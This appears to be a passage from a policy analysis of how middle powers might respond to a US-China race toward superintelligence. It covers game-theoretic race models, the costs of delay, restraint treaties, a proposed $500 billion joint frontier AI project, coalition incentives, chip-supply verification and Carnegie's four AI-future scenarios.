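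The model includes only the two racing states. The paper suggests adding more players, but these would also be racers, and it predicts that they would make a pause harder. If the model included a country that cannot race and would be equally well off under either winner, that country would prefer a mutual pause at any risk above zero, because one of the two states would still win after the pause, but safely. However, the model leaves out any harm from waiting, which for some countries is the main objection to a pause.

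### Whether the race is a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman also consider only the United States and China. They accept two assumptions behind the case for racing: that ASI would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put survival first. But they argue that the same assumptions make racing self-defeating. To win, a state has to avoid a war with its rival, keep control of the AI, and stop the few people in charge of it from overthrowing their own democracy.

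They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, the text implies that it gets 2 and the other gets nothing, although the printed table swaps these two payoffs. If *q* is the chance that the rival cooperates, a state should cooperate when

10q > 2q + 1 × (1 − q)

which means when *q* is above one ninth, or 11%. Even poor verification might provide that much confidence. But the result depends on how little a state gains by racing alone. If that were worth 8, the required confidence would rise to 33%, and if it were worth more than 10, each state would race even if it fully trusted the other.

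The two papers are less compatible than their conclusions suggest. In Katzke and Futerman's paper, states consider domination by a rival as bad as extinction. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, that means setting *L* at zero and *W* at one. Two equal states with little uncertainty would then race at a 15% risk, and would accept a mutual pause only if the risk were about 50%. A pause would be in their interest only if the three dangers together were very large, or if leaders feared extinction much more than defeat.

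Another example in *The Manhattan Trap* shows how far a bystander's interests can differ from a leader's. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it develops ASI, and a 20% chance that China will develop it if America does not. Since it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it goes ahead. If a Chinese project would also have a 10% chance of losing control, American restraint would cut the overall chance of losing control from 10% to 2%. Uruguay might much prefer this, but Taiwan might not, because it has more to fear from Chinese dominance.

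### Delay costs lives and growth

About 60 million people die each year. Nearly five million of them are children under five, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. If AI could cure diseases or make poor countries grow faster, people would die because it was delayed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and finds that people alive today should often accept a high risk of catastrophe for the chance of much longer lives. Giving more weight to the worst off strengthens his case for speed. In many of his scenarios, though, it is best to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

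The more lives AI would save, the more a delay must reduce the risk of extinction to save lives overall. Suppose AI would prevent a tenth of child deaths. A five-year delay would then lead to about 2.4 million deaths that AI would have prevented. In a world of 8.3 billion people, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the probability of extinction by more than 0.03 percentage points. If AI would instead prevent nearly all deaths, the same delay would lead to 300 million deaths and would have to cut the probability by 3.6 percentage points. Both calculations leave out people not yet born, and including them would greatly increase the number of lives lost to extinction.

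The growth lost to delay also adds up. If AI raised a poor country's annual growth from 4% to 7%, a five-year delay would leave its economy 13% smaller after 20 years than without the delay. Progress could be far faster than this. Rendall and colleagues report that more than half the participants in the 2023 expert survey saw at least an even chance of technological progress becoming over ten times faster within five years of AI surpassing people at most tasks. But Katzke and Futerman expect control to be hardest when AI improves fastest, because methods that work on one system may fail on a much stronger one. So racing may be most dangerous in the future where delay would sacrifice the most growth.

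The best reply to the objection is that a country can use existing AI without racing to superintelligence. The eye-disease screening in Bangladesh and the text-message tutor in Ghana needed electricity, phones and trained staff more than they needed a better model. If the leading states paid for such uses as part of an agreement, and this raised the value of restraint to the poor country from 40 to 70, the highest risk it would accept in a race would fall from 56% to 22%. Without such help, the poor country's government could reasonably oppose restraint that a richer country would welcome.

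### Disagreement about the odds

Nobody can show that the risk of catastrophe is 30%, or even 3%. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something similarly bad. Rendall and colleagues report that 40% of respondents saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, but this is a different and less alarming outcome, since people might still control such a system. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence they cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that people once found viruses hard to conceive of too, and viruses still did harm.

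A government only needs to judge whether the risk is above or below its threshold, not estimate it precisely. At the 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues use, the ally would be almost indifferent, because a race would be worth 102 to it and restraint 100. If the ally instead thinks risks of 5% and 40% are equally likely, the average is 22.5%, so it prefers restraint to an immediate race, by 100 to 93.

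The ally would do better still if the leading states waited until researchers knew more. If the risk proved to be 5%, a race would be worth 114, and if it proved to be 40%, restraint would still be worth 100. The average is 107, so waiting would be worthwhile as long as the delay reduced the ally's payoff by less than seven. This makes testing and research into AI risk valuable even to a government that doubts the danger. But this holds only if a few years of research would settle how large the risk is, and experts have disagreed about that for more than a decade.

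### A freeze could protect the leaders

Many governments have seen an agreement on dangerous technology protect the advantage of the states that already had it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear powers and barred its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons, which is one reason India never signed. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *Is AI really getting out of control?* that people should take Anthropic's warning about AI seriously, but not let it be used as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories. For example, a licence that only the richest companies could afford might exclude Mistral but not OpenAI.

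A limit on how capable AI may become, unlike a limit on who may develop it, would let other developers catch up with the leaders. If the limit were set at today's level, open-weight models, now four months behind, might reach it within about that time. The frontier premium would then shrink, and countries without frontier AI would become safer and also move closer to the leaders. The leaders would still have their advantage in chips and customers, and could develop better models in secret if nobody checked.

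A race may also preserve the ranking of countries or widen the gaps between them. A middle power with little chance of reaching the frontier gives up little by promising not to try. A country such as India would give up more, because it could become a serious competitor within a few decades.

### What people and governments ask for

Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству* reports on a Politico survey in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. Depending on the country, 45% to 51% of respondents wanted to slow AI down, while 31% to 40% wanted more powerful models. Between 55% and 65% thought the risk of AI destroying humanity was at least moderate.

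Support for slowing AI varies little across the six countries, which suggests that people do not judge AI by their country's place in the race. If they did, Canadians and Spaniards should favour slowing it much more than Americans do. Respondents may be thinking of dangers to themselves and their families, which are similar in all six countries.

Evidence from poorer countries is thinner. A Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa, found that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years (GZERO Media, 2026). Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) drew on interviews with 28,333 adults outside the United States. According to Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant*, no more than 30% of respondents in any country felt more excited than concerned about AI in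 daily life, and only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard "a lot" about AI. These answers do not show whether Kenyans would accept slower growth for a lower risk of catastrophe.

People can also become more positive about AI and more worried about it at the same time. Stanford HAI reports that the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and five in Britain between 2022 and 2025. By September 2026, YouGov was reporting growing worry in Britain. People may like the AI products they use and still fear what companies will build next.

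Governments have asked for controls that stop short of a halt. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland. It asks for mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could verify compliance. In November, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. It covers misuse and loss of control. Neither leading state signed either text.

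These requests may reflect what governments think Washington would accept, so they do not prove that the signatories would reject a pause. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in the same week as the September call. Kenya and South Africa were among the signatories of that call, who asked for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". That wording fits the interests of a poor country in the model.

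## Agreements, joint projects and the obstacles to acting together

The declarations of September and November 2026 called for safer AI but set out no consequences if the leading states ignored them. Under two more ambitious plans, countries without frontier AI would act together, either using trade penalties to stop anyone from building superintelligence or paying for a frontier developer of their own. Both plans would antagonise the United States and would fail if enough members left to make separate deals.

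### A restraint agreement without the leading states

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, by Amadori and colleagues, proposes a treaty that middle powers could start on their own. Members would stop dangerous AI research at home and accept inspections. They would also restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty and limit imports of those countries' AI services. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly bars its members from selling certain chemicals to states that have not joined.

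The treaty would list red lines in AI research and attach a penalty to each. Penalties would start with tighter export controls and escalate to targeted sanctions, then embargoes, and finally total economic isolation. All members would act at the same time, so a leading state could not easily single out one member for retaliation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence and use force.

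The agreement would take effect only once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. A government could therefore sign early without having to punish anyone, and each signature would reassure the others. Approximate 2025 figures, at market exchange rates, show which groups would qualify:

| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
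| European Union | 18% | 5% | No |
| EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa | 7% | 27% | No |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan | 34% | 21% | Yes |

Rich countries cannot meet the population test alone. Developing countries would struggle to meet the GDP test, since Pearls and Irritations' *How to rebuild what the great powers broke* puts the Global South's middle powers at 18% of world GDP. The EU and India could start the agreement by themselves, but India would give up more than most countries by joining because it might one day compete at the frontier. Without India, the rich group in the table would need about 890 million more people to meet the population test.

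A group could also pass both tests but still have little power over the chip supply. The EU and India would control ASML's lithography machines but hardly any advanced fabrication or memory. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would add less than 1% to either total, and China would probably object to Taiwan signing.

The penalties would hurt some members far more than others. Canada's goods exports to the United States are worth about 18% of its GDP, compared with about 3% for the EU, so Canada would need compensation before it joined an embargo. EU sanctions also require the consent of all 27 governments, which makes it hard to promise an immediate joint response.

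The claim of self-defence has a weak legal basis. Article 51 of the UN Charter lets a state defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers extend this to an imminent attack, but a training run in Texas is neither. *Article XII* of a related draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It argues that threats from superintelligence could arise so fast that states may have to act pre-emptively. But the UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which Israel called self-defence. A treaty also cannot take rights away from states outside it, so its members could not make an attack on the United States lawful, even if they promised not to object to one another's attacks.

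Amadori and colleagues accept that their plan depends on starting early. A government that expects superintelligence within a few years may endure any embargo for a chance of total victory. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. If they are right, a treaty that took as long to enter into force as the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than four years after signature, would come too late.

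The Ottawa treaty on landmines is a useful precedent. Canada led the negotiations in 1997, and more than 160 countries eventually joined, although the United States, China and Russia did not. The treaty greatly reduced the use and trade of landmines. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack. Middle powers can evidently agree on a ban without the strongest states, but members may abandon it when they feel threatened by a country that never joined.

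### The draft that starts from Washington and Beijing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, proposes an agreement that would begin with the two leading states, the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both states paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

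An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement. It could later admit states with particular leverage over AI development, which might include the Netherlands, South Korea or Japan. The rules depend on how many computing operations a developer uses to train a model:

- above 10^24, training is forbidden
- between 10^22 and 10^24, it needs approval and monitoring
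- below 10^22, it is free

The upper limit on training compute is low. DeepSeek's R1 model of early 2025 used about four times as much, and California's law sets its threshold for a frontier developer at 10^26 operations, 100 times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods make it possible to train more capable models with the same compute each year. The agreement would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations easier to hide.

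People could keep using current AI, but the low limit would also protect companies that had already trained large models, because nobody else could train a competing one.

MIRI's *Summary* describes the 15 articles of a draft agreement, including procedures for settling disputes and withdrawing. As a last resort, the draft would allow narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. In a separate post, MIRI argues that the agreement could work without every country joining, as long as its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

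The two proposals can be combined. Amadori and colleagues would use inspection rules like MIRI's and add a way to begin while Washington and Beijing refuse to take part. MIRI's coalition would have much more power to enforce the rules, but Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist.

Both proposals also need states to accept intrusive monitoring. Rendall and colleagues compare such schemes with the 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy. The American Baruch Plan would have set up inspections before the United States gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if the United States insisted on inspections before it stopped and China insisted on the opposite order.

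### What a joint frontier developer would cost

*Blueprint for multinational AI development*, published by the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, argues that mid-sized economies could build frontier models together. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) finds that their existing and planned compute would probably be enough within a few years, though keeping up with the frontier would take much more investment. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, puts a price on the idea of roughly $500 billion over four years. He calls his numbers informed guesses, and they add up as follows:

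| Item | Cost in $ billion |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and the data centres for them | 275–300 |
| Payments to win over voters, industries and host regions | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Rented computers until the data centres open | 25 |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity, grid improvements and power plants | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents to write code at the start | 3 |
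| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht's estimate of $3 billion for electricity over the whole period looks low. The data centres would draw 5–6 gigawatts, which would cost more than $3 billion a year at full load and $70 per megawatt-hour. Even several times Leicht's estimate would barely change the total, though. The chips are a much larger uncertainty. Leicht said in an interview on 19 June that the price would rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

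He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders. Their share would average $125 billion a year, or about 0.5% of their combined GDP. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea but doubts they would risk their relations with Washington. The project would work like a private company, with highly paid leaders hired from frontier developers. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" to explain its demands to the company and the company's needs to its own ministers. Treasuries would carry most of the early risk and own the shares, as European governments did with the aircraft maker Airbus.

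Leicht expects a rudimentary model within months of the first data centres opening, and possibly a frontier model within two years of the project's launch. He does not want to bet on an entirely new type of AI, because the known method at least has a clear path to the frontier.

Europe's current plans are much smaller than Leicht's. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in November 2026 that Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories" for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua. These are large computing centres, and the Commission originally described each as having around 100,000 advanced chips. At that size, all seven together would have less than a quarter of the chips in Leicht's plan, and they would be split among many separate users. Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. Leicht considers it misleading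 to compare his project with that spending, because those companies need enough compute to serve billions of people, while his project would at first do mainly research. But once it had a good model, it would have to serve customers too.

### How Washington could stop it

A joint project to build frontier AI would need Nvidia's chips, so the US government could stop it by refusing export licences. It could also put tariffs on unrelated goods, stop sharing intelligence, or persuade AI companies not to sell coding agents to the project. Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for frontier AI development. Since AI agents already do much of the work at frontier developers, a project without good agents would start at a serious disadvantage.

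Leicht's answer is a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked the chips, members would withhold lithography machines, materials and, if South Korea joined, memory. This would threaten Nvidia's business and give the company a reason to lobby for the project. It helps that members would ask only to keep buying chips.

However, the founders Leicht considers likely have the weaker part of this shield. A ban on new lithography machines would work slowly, while the project would stop growing as soon as its chip deliveries ended. Withholding memory would work faster, but South Korea, which could do this, is among the countries he expects to stay out. Leicht calls the shield a highly risky bet, and it would probably fail with only the EU, Canada and Australia.

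### Whether Leicht changed his mind

Leicht describes self-sufficiency as a trap in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, which seems hard to reconcile with the $500 billion project in *The Moonshot*. The two pieces come from much the same period, so their dates do not show that Leicht moved from one view to the other. *The Moonshot* appeared in mid-June 2026, within days of the order against Fable 5, which *Beware the Permanent Periphery* also discusses. In February, *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) had advised middle powers to compete at adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies.

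*The Moonshot* keeps Leicht's earlier advice but adds conditions to it. He still calls access deals and closer integration with American industry the best approach. He would build a frontier developer only if the best AI gives its owners a decisive economic and military advantage and the United States cannot be trusted to share it. He now thinks these conditions are more likely than he once did, writing that "we sceptics have dismissed that future too readily", but he predicts that governments will not pay for the project.

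Leicht rejects cheaper versions of the project. He argues that a developer several months behind does not solve the problem if the United States cuts off access to frontier AI, and that a country can import better AI if access stays open. This is persuasive if access is either permanently lost or reliable, but it does not cover a temporary interruption like the order of June 2026, which lasted 18 days. A company that lost its AI for that long would have been glad to have a slightly worse model. Leicht does favour encouraging such developers through ordinary economic policy, as long as nobody mistakes them for a guarantee of sovereignty.

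*Beware the Permanent Periphery* warns that forcing companies to use weaker domestic AI would make them uncompetitive, yet the joint project might need a protected market to survive. The paper would accept protection if the project reached the frontier. If the project fell short, members would have spent $500 billion and still be tempted to protect a second-rate product.

### The plans compete for the same leverage

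Replying to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj proposes that middle powers first pool their chokepoints to negotiate access to American AI. This would cost far less than $500 billion, and if the negotiations failed, the same coalition could build its own developer. guywj concedes that the United States could undermine either plan by winning over the members one by one.

It is sensible to test a coalition before giving it so much money. But the test would prompt Washington to start looking for substitutes, so the shield might be weaker by the time the project needed it.

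A restraint agreement would also need those chokepoints as leverage. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold lithography machines unless the United States stopped dangerous research, or unless it sold chips to a European project, but it could not credibly promise to resume sales in return for each concession separately. The two aims also conflict, because a joint developer would be a new competitor in the race and would have to train models far above MIRI's limit. Members could offer to close the project if the leading states agreed to stop, but after spending hundreds of billions of dollars they might not want to.

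### Why members might stay out or leave

Free riding is a bigger problem for a restraint agreement than for a joint developer. Suppose ten similar countries each pay 50 for an agreement that is worth 80 to each of them. If one leaves, the weakened agreement is still worth 72 to every country, including the one that left. That country loses 8 but saves 50, so it gains 42, even though all ten would be worse off without any agreement.

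A joint developer can refuse to serve countries that do not pay. A restraint agreement has to penalize outsiders in some other way, because preventing a worldwide catastrophe protects every country, including those that do not join. Trade restrictions that cost a non-member more than 42 would make staying in the agreement worthwhile. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus similarly proposed tariffs on countries that did not join a climate agreement. Tariffs work best when members have the larger market. That is harder to arrange when the most important outsider is the United States, which can respond with tariffs of its own.

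Separate deals threaten both plans. Suppose a plan needs six particular countries, and each has an 80% chance of turning down an American offer. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all six stay is only 26%. If the plan needs only three countries, the chance is 51%. But one departure would probably encourage others. A coalition should therefore avoid depending on many members for things that only they can supply.

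The American offer could be good. Leicht asks whether Britain would refuse large investments in data centres and a broad exemption from export controls. Forethought advises allies to help the United States beat China in return for a stake in the result, which is nearly the opposite of joining a coalition that might confront the United States. To discourage departures, Leicht proposes that members contribute most of their money and other resources at the start and forfeit their share of the company if they leave. These terms would also make countries more afraid to join.

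Members of the joint project would have to trust one another with secrets as well as money. A country that left could take its engineers' knowledge with it, and a careless member could let foreign spies copy the model. Leicht prefers a group of liberal democracies partly for this reason. Such a group would exclude the Emirates, which has the energy and capital the project needs. A restraint agreement cannot be so selective, because its members' combined population must be large enough to meet its population test.

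Developing countries have their own doubts about these clubs. Leicht would let other countries pay for guaranteed access "one rung below" the members, without full voting rights. This might keep decisions fast, but Brazil could reasonably ask why it should finance another company it does not control. *Whose Middle Power Moment?* (2026), from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), notes that calls for middle powers to unite often leave it unclear whether they include the Global South. It predicts that Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa will cooperate best on specific issues, such as critical minerals and climate finance. A restraint agreement would give such countries more bargaining power than a joint developer would, because rich members could not start the agreement without them. They could ask for money, medicine or access to existing AI in return for signing.

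### Middle-power diplomacy in 2026

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, made the best-known appeal for cooperation at Davos in January 2026. According to The Jakarta Post's *The promise of a middle power alliance* (2026), he told countries between the great powers that they could "compete with each other for favor" or combine. Emerson (2026), in *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity*, argues that the idea can progress only if the EU plays a major part. Carney suggested building coalitions issue by issue, according to Hague (2026), so he was not proposing a single bloc for AI or anything else.

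Carney's own government shows how hard it is to avoid separate deals. Dubach notes that days before the speech, Carney agreed a preliminary arrangement in Beijing that let 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year into Canada at a tariff of 6.1%. Reducing dependence on the United States was consistent with the speech, but Canada made this deal alone. Five months later, at the G7 summit, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition on AI risks, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The article also quotes an adviser at a meeting in Ottawa that week, who said "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development.

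Canada has made more progress with Europe on defence. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, which argues for a British-Canadian partnership on AI, notes that Canada was the first country outside the EU to join SAFE, a €150 billion programme for buying weapons. Britain's talks about joining SAFE broke down in November 2025 because Britain and the EU, though close allies, could not agree on how much Britain should pay. Agreeing on how to divide up a $500 billion AI project would be much harder.

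Britain also wants to cooperate without upsetting Washington. In April, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced work on AI security with countries such as France, Germany and Canada but said it should not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to do more. Britain can bring countries together. University of Bath's *The UK and Canada* notes that in 2026 it convened more than 40 countries over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz and declined to support an American naval blockade. But that crisis threatened trade immediately, and none of those countries had to give up a valuable technology.

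Large summits have produced little that is binding. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted little progress on governance from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February and described smaller meetings as more promising. Dozens of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration, but it contained no binding commitments.

That same month, 85 countries discussed military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) reports that the United States and China refused to sign a non-binding declaration on principles such as human oversight of weapons. Digital Pakistan counts only 35 signatories. At least 48 countries besides the United States and China therefore did not sign, which suggests that great-power opposition was not the only obstacle.

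UN bodies find it hard to both include everyone and reach decisions. The group that has discussed autonomous weapons from 2024 to 2026 works by consensus, according to SIPRI, so a single government can block its conclusions. The General Assembly can act by majority, and in February 2026 it appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to two, with the United States opposed. The panel can assess evidence but cannot give orders. A majority of countries can therefore create an institution over American objections, as long as the institution has no power over American companies.

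### The sceptics' case

In The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman argues that smaller countries are already dangerously dependent on the great powers and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. He wrote in November, just after the presidents of the United States, China and Russia had met in Shenzhen, a meeting he found chilling even though they agreed on nothing significant. The Atlantic Council's *Don't fall for the middle-power mirage* (2026) likewise calls cooperation among middle powers an aspiration that they cannot currently achieve.

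Past experience gives some reason to doubt that middle powers can act together. France and Germany launched the Alliance for Multilateralism in 2019, and 60 states joined, but International Policy Digest (2026) finds that it had little lasting effect. One contributor to GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* denies that any middle-power movement exists.

Middle powers have also managed to cooperate without a leader. After the United States abandoned the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2017, the other 11 members, including Japan, Canada and Australia, completed a version of the trade agreement without it. The Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* compiles a database of agreements that middle powers use to work around the United States and China. But all members of a trade agreement gain something soon after they join, and Washington has little reason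 to punish them for joining. A restraint agreement or a joint AI project would require members to give something up before they benefit, and to resist American pressure for years.

Waiting may make cooperation harder. Bremmer (2026) warns that the United States and China could lock developing countries into bilateral arrangements for infrastructure, digital systems and security. A country whose ministries run on one leading state's AI would have more to lose by joining a coalition against that state.

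### Openings inside the leading states

Some people in the American AI industry also want slower progress. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. BetaKit reported that an unnamed advocate at the Ottawa meeting, who had recently visited California, said staff at several leading developers wanted middle powers to act. The advocate's account is second-hand, but the letter shows that the concern is widespread.

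In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes laws that would require outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would help established companies at their competitors' expense.

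Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, so a single 90-day wait would use up less than half of the American lead. But if a developer produced two much stronger models a year, the waits could add up to six months, and the lead would nearly disappear unless China also slowed down. Slowing development at home could therefore give Washington a reason to seek an agreement with Beijing, which most countries outside the race cannot bring about themselves.

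Leicht thinks China would have to make large concessions in return. In the June interview, he argued that an equal slowdown would hurt the United States more, because its whole strategy depends on advanced AI, while China is catching up in chipmaking. He would prefer a ban on closed loops in which AI systems keep improving themselves, because governments could hardly supervise such loops. A coalition of middle powers could adopt the same ban as its first red line. The leading states would have to give up less than under a general halt, and most members would give up nothing, because they have no such systems.

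Beijing has shown more interest in international institutions than in limits on its own companies. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with headquarters in Shanghai. Rendall and colleagues suggest that bringing Chinese experts into existing AI safety forums would be an important first step.

A serious AI accident could change what governments are willing to accept. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) considers coordination close to impossible under present conditions and advises states and companies to prepare now for what they would agree to after an AI crisis. Such preparation takes few resources, and middle powers could do it without anyone's permission. It would not help if the first serious accident left no chance to respond, as people who fear a sudden loss of control expect.

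### What a third party could verify

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would suspect the other of cheating, but neither would want to let its rival see inside its data centres. A third country could inspect both and report only whether they had kept to the limits. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for research proposals with about $10 million in funding, lists neutral verification and independent testing among the most useful roles for middle powers.

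Middle powers could develop ways to inspect AI chips before the leading states agree to anything, as countries have done for nuclear weapons. In 1976, on a Swedish proposal, governments set up a group of scientists to study how earthquake sensors could detect underground tests. When states signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests twenty years later, much of the detection system already existed. From 2007, Britain and Norway practised inspections in which Norwegians could check a mock warhead without learning how to build one.

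The chip supply chain offers a starting point for checking how many AI chips governments declare. Suppose an AI chip needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory and the world's producers ship 80 million stacks, enough for 10 million chips. If governments declare only 9.2 million, inspectors know to look for the other 800,000. South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands could provide much of the data for such checks, and companies there might share sales records with a neutral body more readily than with Washington or Beijing.

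How well this works depends on the size of the forbidden project:

chips needed = training operations / (operations per second per chip × seconds of training)

Supply records might reveal a very large secret project, but they could not be used to enforce MIRI's upper limit of 10^24 operations per training run. A modern chip performs about 2 × 10^15 useful operations a second, or roughly 1.7 × 10^22 in 100 days. Finishing a run in that time would take about 58,000 chips for 10^27 operations and 58 for 10^24. If 10 million chips were being tracked, an accounting error of one in a thousand could hide 10,000. Scher and colleagues would supplement the records with surprise inspections, monitoring of electricity use, intelligence gathering and protection for whistleblowers.

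It might also be hard to find an inspector that is both skilled and neutral. Britain has one of the most experienced government institutes for testing AI, but China would hardly regard such a close American ally as neutral. Singapore and Switzerland would be easier to accept, and Singapore has already brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Both countries could hire or train the specialists they lack. Chinese and American inspectors might still insist on making their own checks, as MIRI's draft allows. The neutral country would then mainly settle disputes over what they found.

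Testing models is a different task, and middle powers can already do it. Testers can show that a model helps users attack a power grid, but they learn nothing from this about a more dangerous model the developer has kept back. They also need access. Britain's institute, despite its reputation, did not get to examine Mythos 5.1 before its release. If a dozen countries agreed to recognise the same tests and made them a condition of sale, a developer that skipped them would lose customers, but one that complied would have to pass only one set of tests instead of 12.

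## Choosing a policy without knowing which future will come

A memory-chip factory takes years to build, and a treaty may take longer to negotiate. Governments therefore have to commit money and diplomatic effort before they know how fast AI will advance or who will control it. A policy that works well in one future can be nearly useless in another.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

In October 2026, Winter-Levy and two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, sorted possible AI futures by how fast the frontier advances and how large the frontier premium is.

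| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slower progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Adopt for Advantage, organisations have time to absorb each new system, and cheap systems are nearly as good as the best. Countries gain by using AI widely and well, so rapid adoption is the natural policy. RUSI recommends it to Britain and Canada, arguing that a near-frontier model is enough for most purposes, apart from some military ones.

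Transform or Die is harsher because competitors get the same cheap AI and progress is fast. A country that needs ten years to reorganise its companies could lose its export markets in three. It would have to adopt AI much faster and have retraining and new taxes ready before the old jobs disappear.

In Tiered Access, the best systems stay well ahead of the rest, so a country needs to be one of the customers the leading state trusts. Slower progress at least gives it time to negotiate and develop something to offer.

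In Chokepoint World, one or a few companies build systems that others cannot copy, because they have far more compute, keep their methods secret and have learned to block distillation. American security agencies push to keep the strongest models from most users, though allied governments may get some access. For some countries, the best policy is to supply something the United States cannot do without.

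Winter-Levy and co-authors say that chokepoints are valuable in almost every future. This is plausible, since a chip supplier earns export income even when it has no need to threaten anyone. Their example is Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before anyone knew that AI would need them. But they chose this example with hindsight, and it is easy to forget the countries that bet on industries that later failed. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, adds that a country may be able to use a chokepoint as leverage only once before its customers find other suppliers. Most countries have no realistic chance of acquiring a chokepoint.

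The two variables also influence each other. If progress depends on ever more compute, it may both be fast and increase the leader's advantage. The world can move between scenarios. In late 2026 it looks closest to Transform or Die, with open-weight models four months behind and at least one leading developer improving its models about twice as fast as before. For 18 days in June, foreign users of Anthropic's best models were in something more like Tiered Access.

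Neither variable measures whether people keep control of AI. Chokepoint World could become a dominance future or a catastrophe future, and a country that had secured access to the best models would be well placed only in the dominance future. Transform or Die could also end in catastrophe, since many developers would have powerful systems.

Governments also often leave out this danger. The Stanford programme reports that debates about AI sovereignty rarely cover cross-border disasters, and that the June order shifted the debates further towards the problem of dependence.

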